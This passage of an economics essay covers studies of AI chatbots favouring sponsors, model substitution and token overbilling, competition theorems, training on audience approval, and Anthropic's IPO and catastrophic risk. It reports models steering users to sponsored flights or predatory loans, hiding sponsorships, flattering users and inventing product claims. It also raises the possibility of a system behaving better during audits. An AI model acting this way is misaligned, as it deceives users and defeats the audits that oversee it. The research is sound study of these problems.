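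Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half of the time. Among models from late 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64 per cent of the time, and to poorer customers 49 per cent of the time.

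A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom favoured the sponsor, but in a disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 failed to mention it 89 per cent of the time, and recommended a harmful service, such as a predatory loan, in 71 per cent of the relevant trials.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, many of these models were directly aligned with the travel company, which also pays for them. A developer that builds what its business customers want may therefore get better at serving the company at the traveller's expense.

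Answers can also be slanted without a sponsor. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models describe news stories about their own makers and about other AI companies. It reports that some models play down their own maker's controversies.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

Businesses that buy access to models through a programming interface face a cruder problem, because they cannot inspect the computer that handles their requests. The seller could use a cheaper model than the one it bills for, on some or all requests. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, using it for three requests in ten would cut the seller's running costs by 24 per cent.

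In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check whether a commercial service's answers match those of the genuine model. They used Meta's Llama models, whose open weights let them run a genuine copy themselves. They gave the same prompts to this copy and to the service, then measured whether the answers differed by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught a range of alterations 77 per cent of the time. They applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match the genuine model's.

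A mismatch does not prove fraud. Providers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which makes it cheaper to run and can make it slightly worse, and some may have configured it wrongly. Either way, the customer gets something other than the original. The test also needs a genuine copy for comparison, and outsiders have none for GPT-6 or Claude. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based on text alone need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. They propose secure hardware that can certify which model is running.

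The bill is also hard to check, because providers charge by the token and the same word can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model produced "hospital" as a single token and the provider reported "hos" and "pital", the customer would pay twice as much for the same text. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, using models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They wrote a program that finds longer ways to split an answer that still look plausible, and showed that it would earn a dishonest provider more than it cost to run. If a provider overcounted tokens by 10 per cent, about $91,000 of a $1 million bill would be overcharge.

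They also proved that charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport, since splitting a word differently doesn't change its length. A later paper by members of the same group, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describes an audit that caught misreporting within about 70 answers and kept the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5 per cent.

Reasoning models make the problem worse, because customers pay for long intermediate text that the provider hides. In *CoIn* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues propose that providers give an outside auditor coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens, so that the auditor can check the tokens' number and relevance without the provider publishing them. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time, but it works only if the provider cooperates. These billing studies show what a dishonest seller could do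 and contain no accusation against any company.

### Which remedies work for which qualities

Reputation deters cheating when customers are likely to discover it. If a company gains $5 by cheating a customer and loses $100 of future business when she finds out, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. That chance is high when ChatGPT gives a user the wrong closing time for a museum, but close to zero when it slants a hotel recommendation, unless a researcher or a former employee exposes the practice. A company like OpenAI could lose millions of customers at once after such an exposure, so it has a good reason to keep its promise about answers, but only if somebody is checking them.

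Disclosure works when an ad is separate from the answer, because the user can ignore the ad. The e-book experiment suggests that disclosure does little when the persuasion is in the answer itself. Readers may know that a book is sponsored without seeing how the descriptions of all the other books have changed. A warning might be more useful if it told people what to do. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight tests on twelve models and tried short requests that travellers could add to their questions. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Adding it is free and takes seconds, but it only helps people who suspect something, and an operator could rewrite the model's instructions to counteract it.

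Independent evaluation is the best remedy for slant, substituted models and padded bills, because an auditor can collect enough answers to see a pattern. It can also reveal missed diagnoses, if doctors test a chatbot on old cases whose outcomes they know. But the auditor has to test the system that customers use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and an AI company could similarly make its system behave better during an audit. Someone also has to pay for the audit, and no single user has enough at stake to do so.

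A business that buys a lot of AI may have enough at stake to test it carefully. A law firm can run a model on 500 closed cases before it signs a contract, and ordinary users benefit if the AI company sells them the same model. This works for accuracy on tasks with known answers, but the law firm has no reason to test how the model treats a lonely teenager. Testing by businesses also fails to protect users when the business's interests conflict with theirs. A travel company that tried out the models in the flight experiment might well choose the one that sold the most expensive tickets.

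Subscriptions remove the advertiser's influence but don't otherwise improve the qualities that users cannot check. A flat fee can even make answers worse in ways users don't notice, because each question costs the company money and it profits from giving a cheaper answer that looks just as good. Charging by usage instead rewards long answers. Neither gives the company a reason to catch an illness if the user would never find out that it had been missed.

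### The case for advertising

Subscriptions also leave out people who cannot pay for them, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. For someone like the farm worker in the translation example, who can spare at most $8 a month, accepting ads may be the only affordable way to get a better chatbot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI linking its ads to free and low-cost access and to its mission of benefiting all of humanity. The latest expansion included Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

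Anthropic offers a free version of Claude, gives discounts to non-profit organisations and trains teachers in more than 60 countries. It says it may consider cheaper plans and regional prices. But it serves far fewer people than OpenAI, and an ad-free chatbot doesn't help people who have no access to it. Ads can also be useful in themselves, by telling people about a product they want and had not heard of.

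Still, advertising does not yet explain why so many people have free access. ChatGPT already had most of its present users when the ads began in February. The ads bring in less than a dollar per user per year, which probably pays for more generous limits rather than for free access itself. OpenAI already lets users on the free plan choose between seeing ads and having fewer messages, so it could learn from their choices how much they value the extra messages. If nearly all of them keep the ads, they presumably think the extra messages are worth it.

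That choice would show what people think of the ads they can see, but not of any influence on the answers. If OpenAI keeps its promise, free users give up a little attention and get a better service. If it ever breaks the promise, it will mainly hurt people who cannot afford ad-free plans, and they could not tell from their own conversations.

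## Whether competition between AI providers corrects the failures

Defenders of markets usually answer complaints about market failure by saying that if a company neglects its customers, a rival can win them by serving them better. Someone who suspects that advertisers are shaping ChatGPT's answers, for example, can switch to Claude or Gemini within minutes. Competition probably explains much of the fall in the price of AI models, and it gives companies a reason to fix a model that writes bad code, because customers can see prices and soon find out whether code runs. Competition less clearly protects customers from slanted answers, especially if every company has a slant of its own.

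Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition between AI providers can correct these failures under certain conditions. A user may do nearly as well with several biased providers as with one that shares her aims exactly. None of the providers needs to have aims close to hers, but their biases have to cancel out.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

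Their main example is a doctor who consults chatbots that drug companies built or sponsored. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make drugs for the same illness. Of every ten patients, six do better on Alder's drug and four on Birch's. The chatbots can tell which drug is better for each patient, but the doctor can't.

The doctor counts one point for each patient who gets the right drug. Each company counts that point too, because it would rather see patients recover, but it also adds 0.6 points for each prescription of its own drug and subtracts 0.6 for each prescription of its rival's. Alder's and Birch's aims therefore differ from the doctor's by equal and opposite biases.

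| What the doctor learns | Patients on the right drug | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| What Birch would reveal if it had no rival | 6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Everything | 10 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

If Alder were the only provider, it would offer a chatbot that revealed nothing useful. The doctor would prescribe Alder's drug to everyone, since it is the right drug for six patients in ten, and Alder would score 12, compared with 11.2 if its chatbot were honest. If Birch were the only provider, its chatbot would recommend Birch's drug to the four patients who need it and to four who don't. Half of those recommendations would be right, so the doctor could do no better by ignoring them.

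With both companies on the market, neither outcome lasts, because one company can raise its score by offering a completely honest chatbot, which the doctor will prefer. When she learns nothing, Birch can go from 0 to 8.8 this way. When she relies on Birch's self-serving chatbot, Alder can go from 2.4 to 11.2.

Similar arithmetic rules out every outcome in which fewer than ten patients get the right drug. Because the biases cancel, the two companies' scores always add up to twice the number of patients on the right drug. If neither company would gain by switching to complete honesty, Alder must already have at least 11.2 points and Birch at least 8.8. Their scores then total at least 20, which is possible only if all ten patients are on the right drug.

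### The general result

In the general model, a user chooses an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*, and she values the result at *u*(*a*, *y*). Each of *k* providers values it at *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*). The providers first commit to their models. The user sees how each model behaves, decides how to use them, and acts on what she learns. Collina and colleagues assume that there are non-negative weights *wᵢ*, which add up to 1, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state:

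|*w₁U₁*(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

So some weighted average of the providers' aims matches the user's aims to within ε. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 is only a convenience. In mathematical terms, the user's utility lies close to the non-negative span of the providers' utilities. In the doctor's case, both weights are one half and ε is zero.

The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, in which no provider would gain by changing its model while the others kept theirs. In every such equilibrium, the user gets at most 2ε less than a provider with exactly her aims would have given her. The proof generalises the arithmetic above. No provider would gain by switching to the user's ideal model, so the switch would not raise the weighted average of their scores. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of her own score, so the switch could raise her score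 by at most 2ε.

If she consults all the providers at once, Collina and colleagues also have to assume that it makes no difference which provider switches. This holds when the ideal model could teach her which action is best. They don't need the assumption if she instead tries all the providers and then picks one, as a business might before signing a contract.

The providers in this model care about what the user does, not whether she chooses them. Birch profits when a doctor prescribes its drug, even if the doctor was following Alder's advice. The model therefore doesn't describe a company that only wants subscriptions. Such a company has the ordinary commercial reason to serve users well, provided users can tell that it does.

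Opposite interests between the companies are not enough either. Suppose Alder and Birch cared only about prescriptions, not recovery. Their scores would always add up to zero, and no weighted combination of them would match the doctor's aim. She might still get good advice, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

### Many users with different aims

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many users who want different things. They assume that each provider's aims divide into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's aims match some weighted combination of the parts about her. If providers can give each user a different model, for example by drawing on past conversations, every user does nearly as well as she would with a provider that shared her aims and knew what all the providers know.

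Personal models matter because they let a provider win over one badly served user without changing what it offers everyone else. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the result can fail completely. The researchers prove this with an example, simplified here to two savers, Ines and Karl. Each wants to know which of a hundred shares will do well, and without advice each does best to buy none. The first provider gains 1 point if Ines buys the right share and 3 points if Karl buys nothing. The second gains 1 point if Karl buys the right share and 3 if Ines buys nothing.

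With a single public model, a provider can't tell one saver the truth without telling the other. It would give up 3 points to gain 1, so neither provider says anything useful. With personal models, the first provider can advise Ines privately and collect 4 points. The second then loses its 3 points whatever it does, so it advises Karl to get at least 1. Both savers end up well informed, and each provider gets 1 point instead of 3. The savers benefit because the providers can't maintain the silence that would earn both providers more.

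A public model can still serve everyone if the providers' own aims are weighted sums of their users' aims and the providers can reveal everything they know. This condition is harder to satisfy, and the researchers show that the arrival of one new user can make it fail.

Personal models also carry a risk that the theorem excludes. It assumes that users correctly judge whatever a provider offers them, so a provider can't use what it knows about Ines to mislead her. A real company that has stored years of her conversations may have a good idea of which slant she wouldn't notice.

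### Whether real providers' biases cancel

Providers' biases may cancel because the companies have opposing commercial interests, like the drug makers, or because every company tries to serve users but errs in a different direction. For the second case, Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers are enough. Suppose a user has ten possible actions, the world has ten possible states, and she wants 95 per cent confidence that the providers' average is within 0.1 of her aims on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula gives about 415 providers. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is conservative, but only a handful of companies sell the leading models.

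That calculation also assumes that the providers' errors are independent. If all the providers are biased in the same direction, adding more of them doesn't help. Suppose some of the doctor's patients need no drug, and Alder and Birch each gain two points from any prescription, whichever drug it is for. Neither would gain by telling her which patients to leave untreated, so she might not find out even though the two compete.

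Real models seem to share some biases. Most models in the flight-booking tests favoured the sponsor, and chatbots tend to endorse users' actions more readily than human advisers do. If companies train their models on users' approval, someone who leaves one flattering chatbot may well end up with another.

The models differed a great deal in how often they favoured the sponsor, though, and such differences are useful. When providers have the same bias in different amounts, the best weighting puts all the weight on the least biased one. A single fairly honest provider can then protect users from the others, but the theorem guarantees users little more than they would get from that provider alone.

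Collina and colleagues tested how well combinations of models match people. In one test, they gave language models 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films. The best weighted combination matched the average human rating with over 70 per cent less error than the best single version, but the simple average of all 100 did worse than that version. Averaging would have removed most of the errors if they had been independent, so the versions evidently shared some, as one would expect from rewordings of the same instruction.

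In another test, weighted combinations of nine language models matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did. This suggests that variety helps. But the researchers measured average error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error across every action and state. They also studied models' answers, which are easier to observe than a company's aims.

### Training models to win over an audience

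In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when models learn to compete for people's approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

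For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people gave their thoughts and chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou trained the model further on the message that the majority preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. They then compared the trained model with the original on 1,024 new sources per task, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. The second method gave these results:

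| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Problem | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
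| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also checked for populist language in the campaign statements and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. They tested two models for five kinds of problem, and the problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

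The percentages in the paper's abstract make some of these changes sound larger than they are. A 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation means that about three more posts in every hundred contain it. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

After training, Llama won about six more sales contests in a hundred than an even match would give, but only about one more pitch in 300 contained a misrepresentation. Unless GPT-4o missed many misrepresentations, most of the extra sales probably came from something other than deception, such as livelier writing. That isn't very reassuring, because a company that looked only at its sales would see the improvement and have no reason to look for the false claims.

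The main weakness of the experiment is its audience. The simulated people never received a product or warned their friends about one, so sellers faced no consequences for false claims. Some of them were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead used an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The test for disinformation is also crude, because it detects only numbers that were not in the source and would miss an invented quotation.

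El and Zou also ran one test with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, which is close to the simulated result. So training on simulated people can produce pitches that real people like. But the participants didn't buy anything, and the test covered only sales and one model. El and Zou accept that real users might know enough to punish invented claims.

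### Who pays for safety when firms compete

Many of an AI company's customers are businesses that lose money if the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a supply chain in which one company provides a model to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies that use the model in a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty. The provider can make such accidents rarer for every agency through extra safety training, and each agency can add its own training.

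Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers raises the agency's profit but not the industry's. Suppose there are five agencies, their trips score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency's chatbot then gets about 50 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

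That may still be too little training. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for the firms and their customers together, and in this example the agencies fall about 3 per cent short of it. With eight agencies, training would slightly exceed that level. But this measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the right amount of training is probably higher.

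More competition can reduce spending on safety, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs. In the same example, going from two agencies to ten would cut the safety training for each chatbot by about a third.

The provider may also spend too little on training because it negotiates fees with each agency separately and recovers only part of the benefit that training brings to all of them. The agencies would pay for more training as a group, but they have no joint negotiation with the provider. If they make up the shortfall themselves, travellers lose nothing, but each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

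Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes the provider isn't liable for accidents. The main model has only one provider, so its results are about competition between firms that use AI and don't settle how several providers would behave.

### Why these results need not conflict

Competition makes chatbots honest in the theorem, makes sales pitches slightly less honest in the experiment, and makes travel agencies more careful in Tsoy's model. These results are compatible because customers' knowledge and companies' costs differ in each case.

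The doctor in the theorem knows how often each chatbot would mislead her before she chooses one. If Birch's chatbot recommends Birch's drug too often, she takes that into account and may leave. El and Zou's audience saw only two pitches at a time, so nobody could learn that one seller invented materials more often than the other, and a false claim worked as well as a true one. If the same people had bought fifty watch cases from each seller, the false claim about silicone would probably have started to reduce that seller's sales. Tsoy's agencies pay for their accidents, so they don't have to discover anything about them.

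Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes a user who makes the best possible use of the models and draws correct conclusions from their answers. They also prove a version of the result for a user who sometimes picks a worse action, with a probability that falls as the action gets worse, but this user still interprets the answers correctly.

The theorem is therefore most convincing for a buyer like the law firm that tests a model on 500 closed cases, and much less convincing for a woman who asks one question about a mattress. If the advice is a credence good, she may not be able to tell which chatbot gives better advice even after years of experience. Independent tests would give competition a better chance of protecting her.

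### People who are in no user's utility

Even if providers' biases cancel, users can't be fooled, and each user has a personal AI model that serves her perfectly, a guarantee to every user doesn't cover anyone else. In Collina and colleagues' model with many users, a user's gain depends only on her own action and the state of the world. The model therefore leaves out harm from other users' choices, such as the harm to the student who stays off TikTok, and it leaves out people who don't use the product.

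A provider counts as biased even for caring about other people. Suppose that 100 people with sore throats ask a chatbot whether antibiotics would help, in a country where anyone can buy them. A course would help each patient get better a day sooner, which is worth 1 point to them, but it would do 3 points of harm to other people by helping resistant bacteria to spread. A provider that cared about those people might play down the benefit. If a rival shares the patients' aims exactly, it meets the theorem's condition by itself, so in every equilibrium the patients get what they want, gaining 100 points in total while other people lose 300.

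The same thing can happen with image editing. A man who wants a photo of a colleague altered to show her naked will think a chatbot that refuses is a bad product, and a company without that safeguard can win his business. Competition may also push companies to develop new models faster, putting people who have never used one at risk.

The theorem allows users to care about strangers. A patient who counted a stranger's point as worth more than a third of her own would decide against the antibiotics, and a provider that served her well would tell her about resistance. This protects outsiders only as far as users think of them and give them enough weight, and the man who wants the picture gives his colleague very little weight.

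Making all providers liable for harm to outsiders might solve this problem where adding more providers would not, because users could not escape the resulting caution by switching. In the theorem's terms, concern for outsiders would become a bias that all providers share, which competition does not remove.

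## Anthropic's stock-market listing and the people who cannot bid

Liability protects outsiders only if they can sue and the company can pay. Neither is likely for the largest harms that AI might do, because some of the victims may not have been born yet and the damage could be many times what any company is worth. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI might do harm on that scale before it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

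The listing is also the best available test of the argument that sales are good because of the work they pay for. No company has raised more in a public offering, and Anthropic had to disclose much about what it owes, who controls it and what it thinks could go wrong.

### What Anthropic told investors

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. The shares ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

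In its prospectus, the document describing a company to investors before a listing, Anthropic commits to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times counts 42 mentions of this "Company Purpose", which Anthropic admits it may not achieve.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In their letter to investors, the founders name four kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter*, 2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include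 blowback from runaway AI* also reports a warning that AI might progress faster than Anthropic can evaluate and safeguard new models.

Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly because investors who lose money may sue over one that a company left out. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus therefore don't show how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus closely on his blog, thezvi, thinks the company played the danger down to sound like a normal business.

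### Who can enforce the purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter.

In an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the difference this makes. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, turning down his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken the public into account.

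The directors could also have accepted the offer, because the law leaves the balance to their judgment. It protects any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If criminals use an AI model to wipe a Lagos hospital's records, a patient there might have an ordinary negligence claim, but she can't sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting humanity, and someone who will be born in 2090 can't bring either claim.

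Ordinary shareholders don't control Anthropic either. Its seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Los Angeles Times reports that this arrangement will last until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to a representative of humanity, and its five trustees gain nothing financially from Anthropic's success. They elect three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't direct everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

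Outside investors cannot vote Anthropic's founders out for refusing profitable work. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, the company warns investors that its governance may produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Investors still have some influence because they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would shrink the savings of employees who hold stock.

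### Why future people have no demand

A child who can't afford a chatbot may have a parent who buys one for her, but people who will be born in the next century have no money now and no way of telling a company what they want. There will probably be many of them. Even if births fell to 100 million a year, well below today's level, 10 billion people would be born in the next hundred years, more than are alive now.

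Markets take some account of the future. A landowner may plant oaks that she won't live to cut, because she can sell the half-grown trees to somebody younger. Similarly, Anthropic's share price depends on revenue that investors expect years from now, some of it from people who have never used Claude. But future people affect the share price only to the extent that Anthropic can eventually charge them, and investors discount those payments for every year they have to wait. If investors want a 7 per cent return, $1,000 that a customer will pay in 2100 is worth less than $7 to them today.

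Economists call this shrinking *discounting*. At an annual rate *r*, an amount *X* that arrives in *t* years has a value today of:

present value = *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

For $1 trillion of harm in 100 years, the choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Annual rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $1.2 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion |
| 0% | $1 trillion |

These rates come from real policy. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells American agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent, though it lets them add a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. The withdrawn 2023 version used 2 per cent.

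### Discounting money and discounting lives

Discounting future money makes sense because money held today can be invested. If a fund reliably earns 2 per cent above inflation, $138 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century. Spending $300 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of property damage in 2126 would be wasteful, because investing $138 billion would be enough to compensate the victims in full.

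This assumes that somebody sets up the fund, that nobody raids it in the meantime, and that money can make up for the loss. A fund can pay for a flooded warehouse, but it can't compensate people who have died, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive the money.

Discounting lives themselves is much harder to defend. At 7 per cent, one death today would count for more than 860 deaths in 100 years. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later "ethically indefensible". His work led to a formula that separates the two kinds of discounting:

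*r* = δ + η*g*

δ (delta) is the rate at which we count people's welfare for less just because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of income per person, and η is the same number as in the distributional weights for poor and rich users. The second term discounts a dollar in 2126 because the person who gets it will probably be richer than we are. With δ at zero, η at 1.3 and growth at 1.5 per cent, *r* is about 2 per cent. One can therefore arrive at the $138 billion without treating anybody as less important because of her date of birth.

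The formula also shows that discounting is a mistake if a catastrophe leaves people steadily poorer, since *g* would then be negative. With income falling by 1 per cent a year and η at 1.3, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years would count as $3.7 trillion today, because it would fall on people with less than we have.

Another reason some economists accept a small δ is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, so a life a century from now counted for about nine-tenths of a life today. That allowance is reasonable for a government planning a sea wall, but it is partly circular for an AI company, because the chance that humanity survives may depend on what the company does.

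Some philosophers hold that extinction would not wrong future people, because people who never exist lose nothing. But even if we count only the people alive today, an AI company has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### What a catastrophe would cost the owners

Suppose Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and could cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Shareholders have *limited liability*, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If they care only about their shares, the cut is worth 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion, to them.

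The benefit to everyone is far larger. At $1 million a life, less than a tenth of what American regulators use, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $8,000 trillion, and the cut is worth $8 trillion. A safety measure that cost $5 billion would leave the owners $3 billion worse off, even though its benefit to humanity would be 1,600 times its cost.

The calculation behind the $8,000 trillion figure requires each person to value a 0.1-point cut in the risk of death at $1,000. Nobody has to pay the $8,000 trillion, which is more than all the money in the world. Added up across everyone, those valuations come to $8 trillion, about 7 per cent of a year's world output, based on the $118 trillion figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The farm worker in the translation example could not pay $1,000, so a survey of willingness to pay would give a smaller total.

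Shareholders would die too, so they also have a personal interest in the cut in risk. If a million shareholders each valued their own lives at $10 million, the cut would be worth another $10 billion to them. They would then pay for the $5 billion measure, but their combined interest of $12 billion would still be only about 0.15 per cent of the benefit to everyone. It may matter more that seven founders control the company and can decide to spend more than the share value justifies.

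The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed smaller catastrophes of this kind in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that an injurer that can't pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care and engages in too many risky activities. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since the premiums would mostly cover losses it could leave to its victims.

Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 10 million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $1 million a life. A safeguard costs $3 billion and cuts the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. It saves $10 billion in expected harm, so it is well worth having. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, but it can pay only $2 trillion. The safeguard therefore cuts the company's expected payment from $4 billion to $2 billion, a saving smaller than the safeguard's cost.

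Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it was careless, can do better. If a court will excuse a company that has the safeguard, the company will buy it, because doing so removes the whole $4 billion of expected payments. But the court has to know in advance which safeguards a careful company would use, and researchers are often still trying to work that out for new AI models. The rule also adds no incentive if the epidemic would ruin the company anyway.

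In the Grok example, a court could make up for victims who never sue by raising the damages. It can't do that here, because the company has no money left to pay them. Governments sometimes make companies buy insurance instead, but Anthropic says in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has money. The recent cases in which AI models broke into other companies' systems might qualify.

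### How much risk faster progress is worth

Slowing AI down also harms people. In his message on the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would lead to treatments that prevented a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8 million of the people now alive. On these invented figures, a one-year pause that reduced the risk by that much would be justified, but an eighteen-month pause with the same effect would not.

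Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, and the larger η is, the faster it rises. His formula gives these results:

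| η | Years before stopping | Income multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

At η = 1, doubling a person's income always makes her better off by the same amount, so she goes on gambling for decades. At η = 2, she soon has most of the benefit money can give her and would rather stay alive to enjoy it. A company that gets some of the extra income but bears almost none of the harm from extinction would want to continue for longer than the optimal time in any row of the table.

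Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, since extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. For someone with 40 years left who could expect 60 with AI medicine, a one-in-three chance of dying immediately would cancel out the expected gain in years.

That reasoning suits people who would die before the treatments arrived if progress were slow. People born in 2150 would get the treatments either way. Earlier progress would leave them a richer world, but they would lose everything if humanity went extinct first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even if one rejects that figure, future people would probably pay for more caution than we do if they could bid.

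### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic expects its customers to supply some of this demand. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can control and understand. He also thinks such control and understanding are necessary to avoid disaster. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company wrote in a September draft of the prospectus that building safe AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

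This is true of much safety work. A bank will pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions, because it loses money when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account. Travel agencies in Tsoy's supply-chain model even spend more on safety than is best for their industry. If the methods that keep a bank's agent under control also work on far more capable models, the bank helps protect everyone.

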